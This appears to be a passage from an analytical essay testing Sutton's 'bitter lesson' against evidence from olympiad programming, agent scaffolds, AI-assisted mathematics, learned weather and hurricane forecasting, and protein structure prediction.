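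Rogers also cites FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had exclusive access to the benchmark's data when it reported its results, and Rogers takes this as a sign that even a leading company relies on task-specific human knowledge. This is weak evidence, because Rogers does not show that OpenAI trained on the problems, and notes that Google's Gemini 3 reportedly did better without such access.

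Rogers argues that synthetic data does not end language models' dependence on human knowledge, because the model that generates the data learned from people. In later slides, Rogers says that synthetic data can teach a model the form of a summary but can't supply the summary's facts. Rogers therefore expects systems that model human knowledge to always depend on human contributions, and wants developers to credit and reward the contributors.

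The best reply is that knowledge a researcher encodes differs from knowledge a system extracts. Someone had to work out and enter Cyc's rule that commercial products are worth more than their inputs. A language model can learn the same regularity from thousands of articles about smelting and baking whose writers never stated it. A larger network can also extract more from the same articles, so the result improves with compute while the human contribution stays fixed. Cyc's rules did not improve when Cycorp bought faster computers. Sutton made the same distinction in his essay when he attributed speech recognition's success to huge training sets.

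This reply answers the charge that pre-training is just hand-written knowledge in another form, but pre-training still depends on human work. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion words. At 1,000 words an hour, people would have needed about half a million working years to write them, some 260 times the labour that went into Cyc. People wrote most of this text for other readers, so the developers got it almost free, but they can't get another trillion words by buying more chips. In the scaling law from Hoffmann's team, enlarging the network doesn't reduce the error from too little text.

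The reply is weaker still when companies pay experts to write problems, model solutions and marking guides specifically for training. Their work is close to that of the specialists behind expert systems, and it faces a similar obstacle, since each subject needs people who know it. Patel makes a related point about reinforcement learning when he calls its training environments "human furnished playgrounds". Examples still differ from rules in that people can add them without checking them against all the earlier ones, as Ngai and Yarowsky had noted.

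How much a model depends on people therefore varies with the subject. Rogers is right that a program cannot invent the facts in a news summary. But when a checker can confirm that a proof is valid or code passes its tests, a model can generate correct material that no person has written.

### Strategies at the informatics olympiad

Programming contests are the closest thing to a direct test of hand-written strategy against further training. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), school students write programs to solve six hard problems. Each problem has several subtasks worth separate points, and contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem. The maximum score in 2024 was 600.

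OpenAI entered the 2024 contest with o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra reinforcement learning on programming. Its engineers also designed a strategy for choosing what to submit. They split each problem into subtasks and had the model write 10,000 programs for each. The model also wrote test inputs, and the system grouped programs that gave the same outputs on all of them. A formula then ranked the groups using a learned estimate of quality and test results, with weights tuned on earlier olympiads. The system submitted the best program from the top group, taking the subtasks in turn, starting with the hardest.

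OpenAI later tried an early version of o3, a more heavily trained successor, on the same problems without this strategy. It gave the model each problem as a whole, had it generate 1,024 programs, and submitted the 50 that took the most compute to generate. A gold medal required about 360 points.

| Model | How it chose programs | Submissions per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | At random | 50 | 156 |
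| o1-ioi | Hand-designed strategy | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | No selection | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3 | Most compute spent | 50 | 395.64 |

The third row shows that o1-ioi had already written programs good enough for a gold medal and mainly had trouble identifying them. Submitting 50 programs at random instead of submitting everything lost 206 points, and the hand-designed strategy recovered 57 of them, a little over a quarter. With further training, o3 did better using at most a tenth as many programs and a one-line selection rule. It had also learned part of the strategy itself. On problems where an answer was hard to check, it often wrote a slow but simple program and compared its outputs with those of its fast one.

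On the contest site CodeForces, the o1-ioi model had a rating of 1807 on its own. Rejecting programs that failed the public tests raised this to 2092, and the complete strategy raised it to 2214. Most of the gain came from this filtering, the simplest part of the design, much as in the chess program Phoenix. The o3 model reached 2724 without using any part of the strategy.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* concludes that learned strategies had removed the need for hand-designed ones. The comparison supports this in practice but does not isolate the cause. The o3 model had more training compute and, for the olympiad test, more recent training data. OpenAI ran that test after the event. It reported no result for o3 with the hand-designed strategy added, which might have raised the score, lowered it, or made no difference. The experiment therefore cannot show that hand-written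 knowledge hinders a stronger model.

People with weaker models have kept using such strategies. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download. Their method also grouped programs by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted from them in turn. A later system, described in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), combines selected problems and reinforcement learning with a designed procedure for refining answers. Its developers used the 2025 olympiad to choose these adaptations, so its score that year is a less independent test than its 2026 score. Hand-written strategy seems to give a head start here, which helps most when people can't train a stronger model.

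### Scaffolding for agents

The same question arises with AI agents, language models that use tools to carry out long tasks. The program around the model, called a scaffold or harness, controls when the model runs, what input it gets, which tools it may use, and what happens to its output. Some scaffolds make the model write a plan first, or set up several copies with different roles. Both reflect someone's opinion about how the work should be done.

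Results on a benchmark of real software faults suggest that the choice of scaffold matters less as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports scores from 33.6 to 53.6 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the scaffold, but only from 73.2 to 77.6 percent for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. Some narrowing was inevitable because the newer models left fewer faults unfixed. The best scaffold had 30 percent fewer failures than the worst with the older model and 16 percent fewer with the newer ones. The 16 percent may overstate the scaffold's effect, since the lowest score came from Opus 4 and at least one of the higher scores came from Opus 4.5.

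In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) ran a better controlled comparison, changing one part of the scaffold at a time while holding the model, hardware and time fixed. Their agents had 24 hours to build machine-learning systems for tasks from past data-science contests, and earned a medal if they would have placed high enough among the human entrants.

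The largest effect came from letting the model open files and run code itself, instead of having a scaffold run the code and report errors. Once the model could do this, elaborate designs brought no significant gain. Performance was about the same under four procedures for choosing which earlier solution to improve. A simpler arrangement, in which one session was told to continue until time ran out, won medals significantly more often than any of the four.

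Adding more agents did not help either. On a set of 14 tasks, a single session won a medal 55.7 percent of the time. Encouraging it to delegate work to other agents lowered the rate to 45.2 percent, and running three sessions side by side gave 52.4 percent. Letting those three sessions message one another gave only 33.3 percent. The uncertainty ranges for this last rate and the single-session rate do not overlap, so this is a rare case of a hand-designed addition doing measurable harm.

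The single session also matched or beat four published scaffolds with every leading model tested. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, one scaffold had a higher average than the single session, though the ranges overlapped. Brilliantov and colleagues compare this pattern to the bitter lesson. They found that the stronger models searched on their own, switching between trying new ideas and refining old ones, as the scaffolds would have made them do.

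*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a contrary result. GAIA's questions require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Before testing five models with three scaffolds, Starace predicted that the most capable models would depend least on the scaffold. Instead, Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of three Anthropic models, had the largest gap in accuracy between its best and worst scaffolds on the harder questions. The gap was 28 percentage points, or 14 points if runs affected by a software fault are included. For GPT-5.5 it was only about 6 points.

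Two features of the experiment probably enlarged the gap for Opus. The scaffold that did worst with it had different tools from the other two, and Brilliantov and colleagues had found that access to tools matters more than any other part of a scaffold. Starace also turned off every model's reasoning mode, and a scaffold that makes a model plan first would help more when the model can't do its usual planning. The two studies are therefore compatible if tools remain valuable while written instructions about how to work lose value. Still, Starace is right to warn that the gap won't necessarily shrink with every new model.

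Some scaffolds may also do something that a model can't easily learn. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) considers the possibility that repeated calls let a small model carry out a computation that would otherwise require a larger model. Such a scaffold would be a way to use more compute, so Sutton would have no reason to object to it.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

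In autumn 2026, language models began to settle famous open problems in mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on about one in eleven.

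The single prompts matter more here than the success rate, because nobody could have written a separate strategy for each of 4,000 problems, and a mathematician who gives only one prompt cannot steer the work once it has started. One general system made progress in hundreds of cases where specialists had not, which strongly supports Sutton's claim that general methods using a lot of compute produce breakthroughs. The result also shows that human data does not limit a model to what people already know, at least when the model can check its own reasoning. Silver and Sutton had written that existing human data could not capture new theorems, which is true of the data itself, but a model that started from that data has now proved many.

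Proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, involved more human help. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. In Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, about seven times the length of mathlib, and the Lean community certified it the next day. A 76,000-line version appeared on 25 November.

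We can't tell how much of this proof to credit to Alpöge. As with the SAT solvers and faster computers, the result may have needed both Alpöge's guidance and Claude's work. Mathematicians had failed to prove the conjecture for more than 160 years without such a model. To find out whether Claude needed the guidance, someone would have to give only the problem statement to a version that had never seen the proof.

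The models had learned definitions, theorems and techniques from people's writing before they proved anything, and people had chosen the problems, so neither result shows that AI can manage without human mathematics. Sutton had also treated mathematics as a separate case a year earlier, because a proof can be checked without contact with the physical world. The results therefore give little evidence about whether language models can learn from experience in a hospital or a factory.

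DeepMind measured how much human games contributed in Go by training a second system without them. A similar test in mathematics would give a learner the axioms, a proof checker and a great deal of compute, but no human theorems or proofs. AlphaProof generated a thousand proofs of its own for every human one. This ratio shows that human proofs can be a small fraction of the total, but not how far AlphaProof would have got without them.

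## Weather forecasting and protein structure

AlphaProof could generate its own proofs because a checker could tell at once whether each one was valid. A weather forecaster has to wait to find out whether a forecast was right, and a biologist may spend months measuring the shape of one protein. But people have exact knowledge in both fields. Physicists wrote down the equations of moving air in the nineteenth century, and chemists know the usual lengths and angles of the bonds in a protein. The bitter lesson should be weakest in these fields, because the knowledge is true and took generations to build.

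### Forecasting from equations

A physics-based forecast starts with an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. Satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations measure only parts of it, so a program adjusts the last forecast for the present moment to fit the new measurements, a step called data assimilation. The forecasting model then divides the atmosphere into boxes and applies the laws of motion, heat and moisture to each. For example, if pressure is higher in the west than in the east, the difference pushes the air between them eastward. The model calculates the changes over a few minutes, updates every box, and repeats until it reaches the forecast date. Clouds and gusts are often smaller than a box, so experts write approximate formulas for their effects.

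In 2015 Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet estimated that forecasts three to ten days ahead had been gaining about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast was as good as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. This linear progress took exponentially growing inputs. Halving the width of a model's grid boxes quadruples their number, even with the same number of vertical layers, and usually requires time steps half as long, so the computation grows eightfold.

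Chaos is another reason why lead time grows slowly. Small errors in the starting state grow roughly exponentially at first. If they double every τ days, a starting error e reaches the largest tolerable error E after

T = τ·log₂(E/e)

days. With τ = 2, halving the starting error adds two days, however small the error already is. A steady gain of one day per decade would require cutting the starting error by 29 percent every decade. The same record is therefore linear in days and exponential in accuracy.

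Better physics, more observations and faster computers have all improved weather forecasts. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) can partly separate their effects, because it also runs a fixed version of its model on decades of old observations. In the northern hemisphere, forecasts from the fixed version have improved much less than ECMWF's regular forecasts, so new observations alone explain only a small part of the gain there. The comparison does not separate the effect of better physics from that of more compute, and the regressions on compute described earlier have the same weakness.

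Physics-based forecasting is hard to place in Sutton's scheme because people wrote its equations by hand, but it keeps improving with more computation. It also had not clearly reached a plateau when learned models arrived. Cangialosi and Martinez (2025), in *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season*, found that in 2024, the year before the US National Hurricane Center began using the new AI models, its forecasts of Atlantic storm tracks were the most accurate on record at every lead time. In the eastern Pacific, however, progress had levelled off in the preceding years.

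### Forecasting from past weather

The physics models could not directly learn from the huge archives of past weather. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez et al., 2022) describes a neural network that learns from them. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then uses that prediction as input for the next step, and forty steps give a ten-day forecast. A state has 227 values, such as temperature, wind and humidity at different heights, for each of about a million points around the globe.

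The network contains no equations of motion. It has 36.7 million weights, few compared with language models, and training adjusted them to make its predictions match the weather of 1979 to 2017 as closely as possible. But the DeepMind team did build in some geometry by having information travel over a mesh that covers the globe evenly, with short links between neighbouring points and long links between distant ones.

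Training GraphCast took about four weeks on 32 of Google's AI chips. One chip could then produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute. ECMWF's best physics model needed about an hour on a supercomputer, although it used a finer grid. GraphCast was more accurate on 90 percent of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time. Most of the combinations where it was less accurate were in the stratosphere, which the team had given little weight in training.

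Part of GraphCast's advantage came from how error was measured. Suppose a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of a city. A forecast that shows half a storm in both places has a lower average squared error than one that shows a whole storm on the wrong side, even though the half-storms will never occur. GraphCast learned to blur its forecasts in this way, while the physics model produces sharp storms. When Lam and colleagues blurred each model's forecasts by the amount that minimized its error, GraphCast was still more accurate on 88 percent of the targets, so blurring explains little of its lead.

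ECMWF made its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), operational in February 2025 and runs it alongside its physics model. It reported that AIFS uses about a thousand times less energy per forecast than the physics model.

### The hurricane record

Hurricanes are a harder test, because forecasters must predict both a storm's track and its intensity. Large air currents steer a storm, while small-scale processes near its centre determine its strongest winds. Forecasters used to rely on global models for the track and much higher-resolution regional models for the intensity.

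In August 2026, Google DeepMind published a *Nature* paper on a single learned model for both. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts for storms from 2023 and 2024 were about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The company equates this with a decade of progress, which matches the historical rate of one day per decade. The model varies slightly at random from run to run, so it can produce many sharp forecasts instead of one blurred average. A 15-day forecast takes less than a minute on one chip, and the model now makes 1,000 of them for each storm.

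The National Hurricane Center's tests are more independent. *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared the models and the center's official forecasts on the same cases. The table shows average track errors in kilometres, converted from nautical miles.

| Forecast | Atlantic, 3 days | Atlantic, 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 3 days | Eastern Pacific, 5 days |
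|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 123 | 321 | 84 | 162 |
| Official forecast | 151 | 312 | 97 | 207 |
| European physics model | 190 | 323 | 131 | 252 |
| US physics model | 238 | 671 | 145 | 295 |

At three days, DeepMind's errors were about 35 percent smaller than those of the European physics model in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. At five days in the Atlantic, the two models' errors were almost equal. The five-day figures come from only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the Pacific, many of them for the same storms, so one unusual hurricane could change them a lot.

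In the table's companion data on intensity, physics models still led for longer-range forecasts in the eastern Pacific. DeepMind's model was the best individual model there up to two days ahead, but regional physics models were better from two and a half days onwards. At five days, the best regional model had an average error of 12 knots, compared with 17 for DeepMind's.

DeepMind's model kept its lead in forecasting storm tracks in 2026. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by 6 September its track errors at five days were up to 30 percent smaller than those of the official forecasts. It only matched the official forecasts on intensity, and both were less accurate than a program that blends several models and corrects their usual errors. When Hurricane Isaias approached Florida in October, the main physics-based ensembles put its landfall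 too far west and at least 24 hours too late, according to Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours.

The official forecasts are an imperfect measure of human skill. The forecasters see DeepMind's output, and they deliberately change their forecasts gradually because an evacuation order is hard to reverse, even though this makes the forecasts somewhat less accurate. They can also use live measurements from aircraft that the model lacks. These figures are therefore more useful for comparing learned models with physics models than for comparing machines with people.

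### Physics in the training data

These networks learn from records of past weather that are partly the product of a physics model. GraphCast trained on ERA5, an archive that ECMWF produced by running a modern forecasting model through old observations, with data assimilation at every step. The model filled in values that nobody had measured, such as the wind at a million points every six hours in 1979. Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center told the news agency AFP that physics-based models built the baseline on which the AI models trained (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). Most learned models also start each forecast from a state that a physics model helped to estimate.

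These weather networks resemble Stockfish's first neural networks, which learned from scores that used hand-written evaluation and then outplayed it. A weather network can outperform the physics model that helped make its training data because the archive also contains real observations. These repeatedly correct the reconstruction of past weather, whereas a forecast has no later observations to correct it.

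But a model can also learn the archive's errors. ERA5's grid is too coarse to resolve the core of a hurricane, so its strongest storms are too weak. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* that AIFS underestimated hurricane winds in 2025 by almost 29 knots on average. They trained a small additional program on storms from 2016 to 2024 to predict the error from the forecast. The correction reduced the average bias to about 2 knots and made AIFS roughly as accurate on intensity as DeepMind's system.

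Maier-Gerber and colleagues blame the 28-kilometre grid and the way AIFS was trained. The grid can't be the whole explanation, since DeepMind's model uses the same spacing. DeepMind also trained its model on experts' estimates of the position and strength of nearly 5,000 storms, based on the available measurements. These human estimates supplied what the physics-based archive lacked. Google DeepMind says it is still an open question why a model with such a coarse grid predicts intensity so well.

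Unprecedented weather is a more serious problem for a system that learns from the past. In 2025 Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found that ECMWF's physics model beat GraphCast and other learned models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times. The learned models underestimated the records, especially those broken by a wide margin. The same year, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues trained a weather network on an archive with every hurricane of Category 3 or above removed. It then greatly underestimated the strength of Category 5 storms. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean, the network could still forecast some there because it had learned from those elsewhere. The equations of motion in a physics model don't depend on examples of strong storms.

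One attractive approach combines physical equations with learning. NeuralGCM, which Google researchers published in 2024, solves the equations for large-scale motion and uses a neural network for clouds and other processes smaller than its grid. Its forecasts were about as accurate as those of the best learned and physics-based systems, and it could simulate decades of climate, which purely learned models of the time generally could not. Even with the equations, it did not extend to climates very different from today's.

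Other methods divide the work between physics and learning differently. *A synergistic approach* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) used dynamical theory to choose small changes to the starting state, then an AI model to calculate the forecasts. These forecasts predicted storm tracks more accurately than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The American Institute of Physics reports that researchers in Hong Kong suggest using a learned model that needs little computation for a first estimate of the track, and a combination of learning and physics for intensity.

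Learned models may come to need less physics. In 2025 a Cambridge-led team published Aardvark, which goes straight from observations to a forecast without data assimilation, though it still used ERA5 in training. GraphDOP, an experimental ECMWF network, trains only on observations. It makes useful forecasts up to about five days ahead, but the established systems are still better. If such networks catch up, the physics model will have been a temporary aid, though satellites and weather stations would still be necessary.

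### What AlphaFold 2 built in

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Since 1994, researchers have tested methods for predicting these shapes in a contest called CASP, using proteins whose shapes have been measured but not published. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won with a median backbone error of about 1 ångström, which is less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

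AlphaFold 2's main input was a set of related sequences from other species. Suppose a positively charged amino acid touches a negatively charged one in the folded protein. If a mutation reverses the first charge, the protein may stop working unless the second reverses too. Across thousands of related proteins, the two positions therefore tend to change together, even if they are far apart on the chain. Biologists had used this clue for years. AlphaFold 2 learned how to interpret it, but its accuracy fell sharply for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences.

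Its designers also built in knowledge of geometry. If amino acid A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 4 from C, then A and C can be at most 9 apart. The network therefore updated its estimate for each pair using the other two sides of every triangle that included the pair. Slides by Keivan (2026) list further assumptions, including a training penalty for overlapping atoms and a final step that adjusted the structure to lower its physical energy. In the stage that produced the coordinates, rotating the input structure rotated the output by exactly the same amount.

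DeepMind tested how much some of these parts contributed. Replacing the rotation-respecting method in the final stage reduced accuracy only slightly, but also removing the step that fed each prediction back for refinement reduced it much more. The parts could partly substitute for one another, so removing them one at a time would have understated their combined importance.

### What later models removed

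AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published in 2024, extended prediction to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It learned to start with randomly placed atoms and gradually move them into a plausible structure. It no longer had built-in rotational symmetry and trained on randomly rotated examples instead. It also dropped the overlap penalties and processed related sequences much less, but kept the triangles.

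On a test of 428 structures, AlphaFold 3 placed 76 percent of small molecules within 2 ångströms of their measured position. Vina, a standard physics-inspired program, placed 52 percent that accurately, even though it was given the measured structure of the protein. But removing built-in chemistry introduced errors. In about 4 percent of cases, AlphaFold 3 produced the mirror image of part of a molecule, which can turn a drug into a different substance, and it sometimes placed atoms on top of one another. It also tended to predict orderly structures for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape, which the developers reduced by training it on predictions from an earlier version of AlphaFold.

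AlphaFold 3's success shows that a leading system can do without the symmetry, but not that removing it helped, because the two versions also differ in training data, training method and the range of molecules they cover. A comparison that changed only the built-in geometry and kept the data and compute the same would be more useful, but nobody has published one at AlphaFold 3's full scale.

ESMFold, which Meta researchers published in 2023, predicts a protein's structure without looking up related sequences. It relies instead on a language model trained to fill in hidden amino acids in millions of protein sequences. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, it averaged 0.83 on a set of recent structures, compared with 0.88 for AlphaFold 2. On the harder CASP proteins of 2020, it averaged 0.68, compared with 0.85 for AlphaFold 2. The language model had learned some of the information that related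 sequences provide, but looking them up still gave more accurate predictions.

Apple's SimpleFold (2025) also removed the triangles, leaving an almost standard Transformer with up to 3 billion weights. On recent structures it reached over 95 percent of AlphaFold 2's score by most measures. But it took its input from a protein language model, and most of its roughly 9 million training structures were predictions by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold. The knowledge Apple left out of the design had already shaped the training data, so SimpleFold does not show that a plain network could have solved the problem in 2020.

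### Fifty years of measurement

AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that began with seven in 1971. To determine a structure, biologists typically produce and purify the protein, crystallize it or freeze it in ice, then work out the positions of its atoms from X-rays or electron-microscope images. The archive's managers put the average cost at about $100,000 per structure. At that price, the training set cost about $17 billion, roughly 85 times as much as Cyc.

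These are measurements rather than rules, so Sutton would count them as material for learning. The popular contrast between compounding compute and linear human effort overlooks them. Biologists now add about 15,000 structures a year to an archive that passed 200,000 in 2023. At that rate, doubling the archive takes over 13 years, and more chips do not speed this up. AlphaFold 2's developers got more from the same archive by having the network predict about 350,000 further structures and also training it on the parts predicted with high confidence. This improved its accuracy, but the network first had to be trained on the measured structures.

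### Larger models that predict mutations no better

Protein sequences are far cheaper to collect than structures, and researchers have hundreds of millions of them, so protein language models should be a favourable case for scaling. Meta's models kept getting better at predicting structure as they grew to 15 billion weights.

Scale has helped less in predicting the effects of mutations. The ProteinGym benchmark compares a model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements from over 200 experiments. A score of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Meta's model with 650 million weights scored 0.41, and the one with 15 billion scored 0.40. GEMME, a small hand-designed program from 2019 based on the evolutionary tree of related proteins, scored 0.46. In 2025 Pascal Notin, one of the benchmark's creators, found that several families of models got worse beyond 1 to 4 billion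 weights.

Chao Hou and colleagues offered an explanation the same year. The models learn how likely a sequence is to occur in nature, and researchers use that likelihood to estimate how well the protein works. A larger model may predict a natural protein so confidently that every mutation looks almost equally bad. It then predicts sequences better but no longer separates harmless mutations from harmful ones. On this account, the plateau arises because the models are trained to predict sequences but tested on the effects of mutations, and learned methods can plateau just as hand-written ones can.

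It may not be permanent. Also in 2025, the company Profluent reported that additional training on laboratory measurements improved its larger models, with up to 46 billion weights, more than its smaller ones. That would restore the benefit of scale, but through more data collected by people.

### Symmetries too numerous to learn

Some physicists have found problems where learning failed until they built in a symmetry. Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, collected their comments in rough notes on Sutton's essay. Kyle Cranmer, a particle physicist, told him that ordinary deep learning was nearly hopeless on some problems in lattice field theory, but that it worked once people enforced the symmetries. Cranmer suspected that learning without them might take exponentially more data and compute. He returned to the subject in *The Bittersweet Lesson* (2025).

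Lattice field theory describes the forces inside atomic nuclei on a grid of points in space and time. Its gauge symmetry means that one can change a mathematical convention separately at every point without changing the physics. Even with two choices per point, a grid with 16 points in each of four dimensions would have 2^65,536 equivalent descriptions of the same state. A large dataset can hold enough rotated copies to teach a network rotational symmetry, but no dataset could cover the gauge symmetry that way, which makes Cranmer's guess plausible. However, a network might still learn the pattern from fewer examples, as Kreiman's did with the numbering of atoms. Nielsen's notes also report experience rather than a measured scaling curve.

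Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed with Cranmer and added molecular simulation, protein folding and computer graphics to the list. He suggested that the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Protein folding has since become a weaker example, because AlphaFold 3 has no built-in rotational symmetry. Weather fits his rule only in part. The equations of motion are very exact, yet learned models still overtook the physics models based on them on most forecasts. But the physics models also depend on rough formulas for clouds and an uncertain starting state, and learned models could improve on both.

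Nielsen favoured hybrids. He guessed, without claiming evidence, that DeepMind's self-taught game programs would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 computers. He also complained that the word "ultimately" doesn't specify when the general method should win. For weather forecasting, the date is now fairly clear. Physics-based forecasting led for about seventy years, and learned models overtook it on most standard measures between 2022 and 2025, after ECMWF released a detailed weather archive that they could train on.
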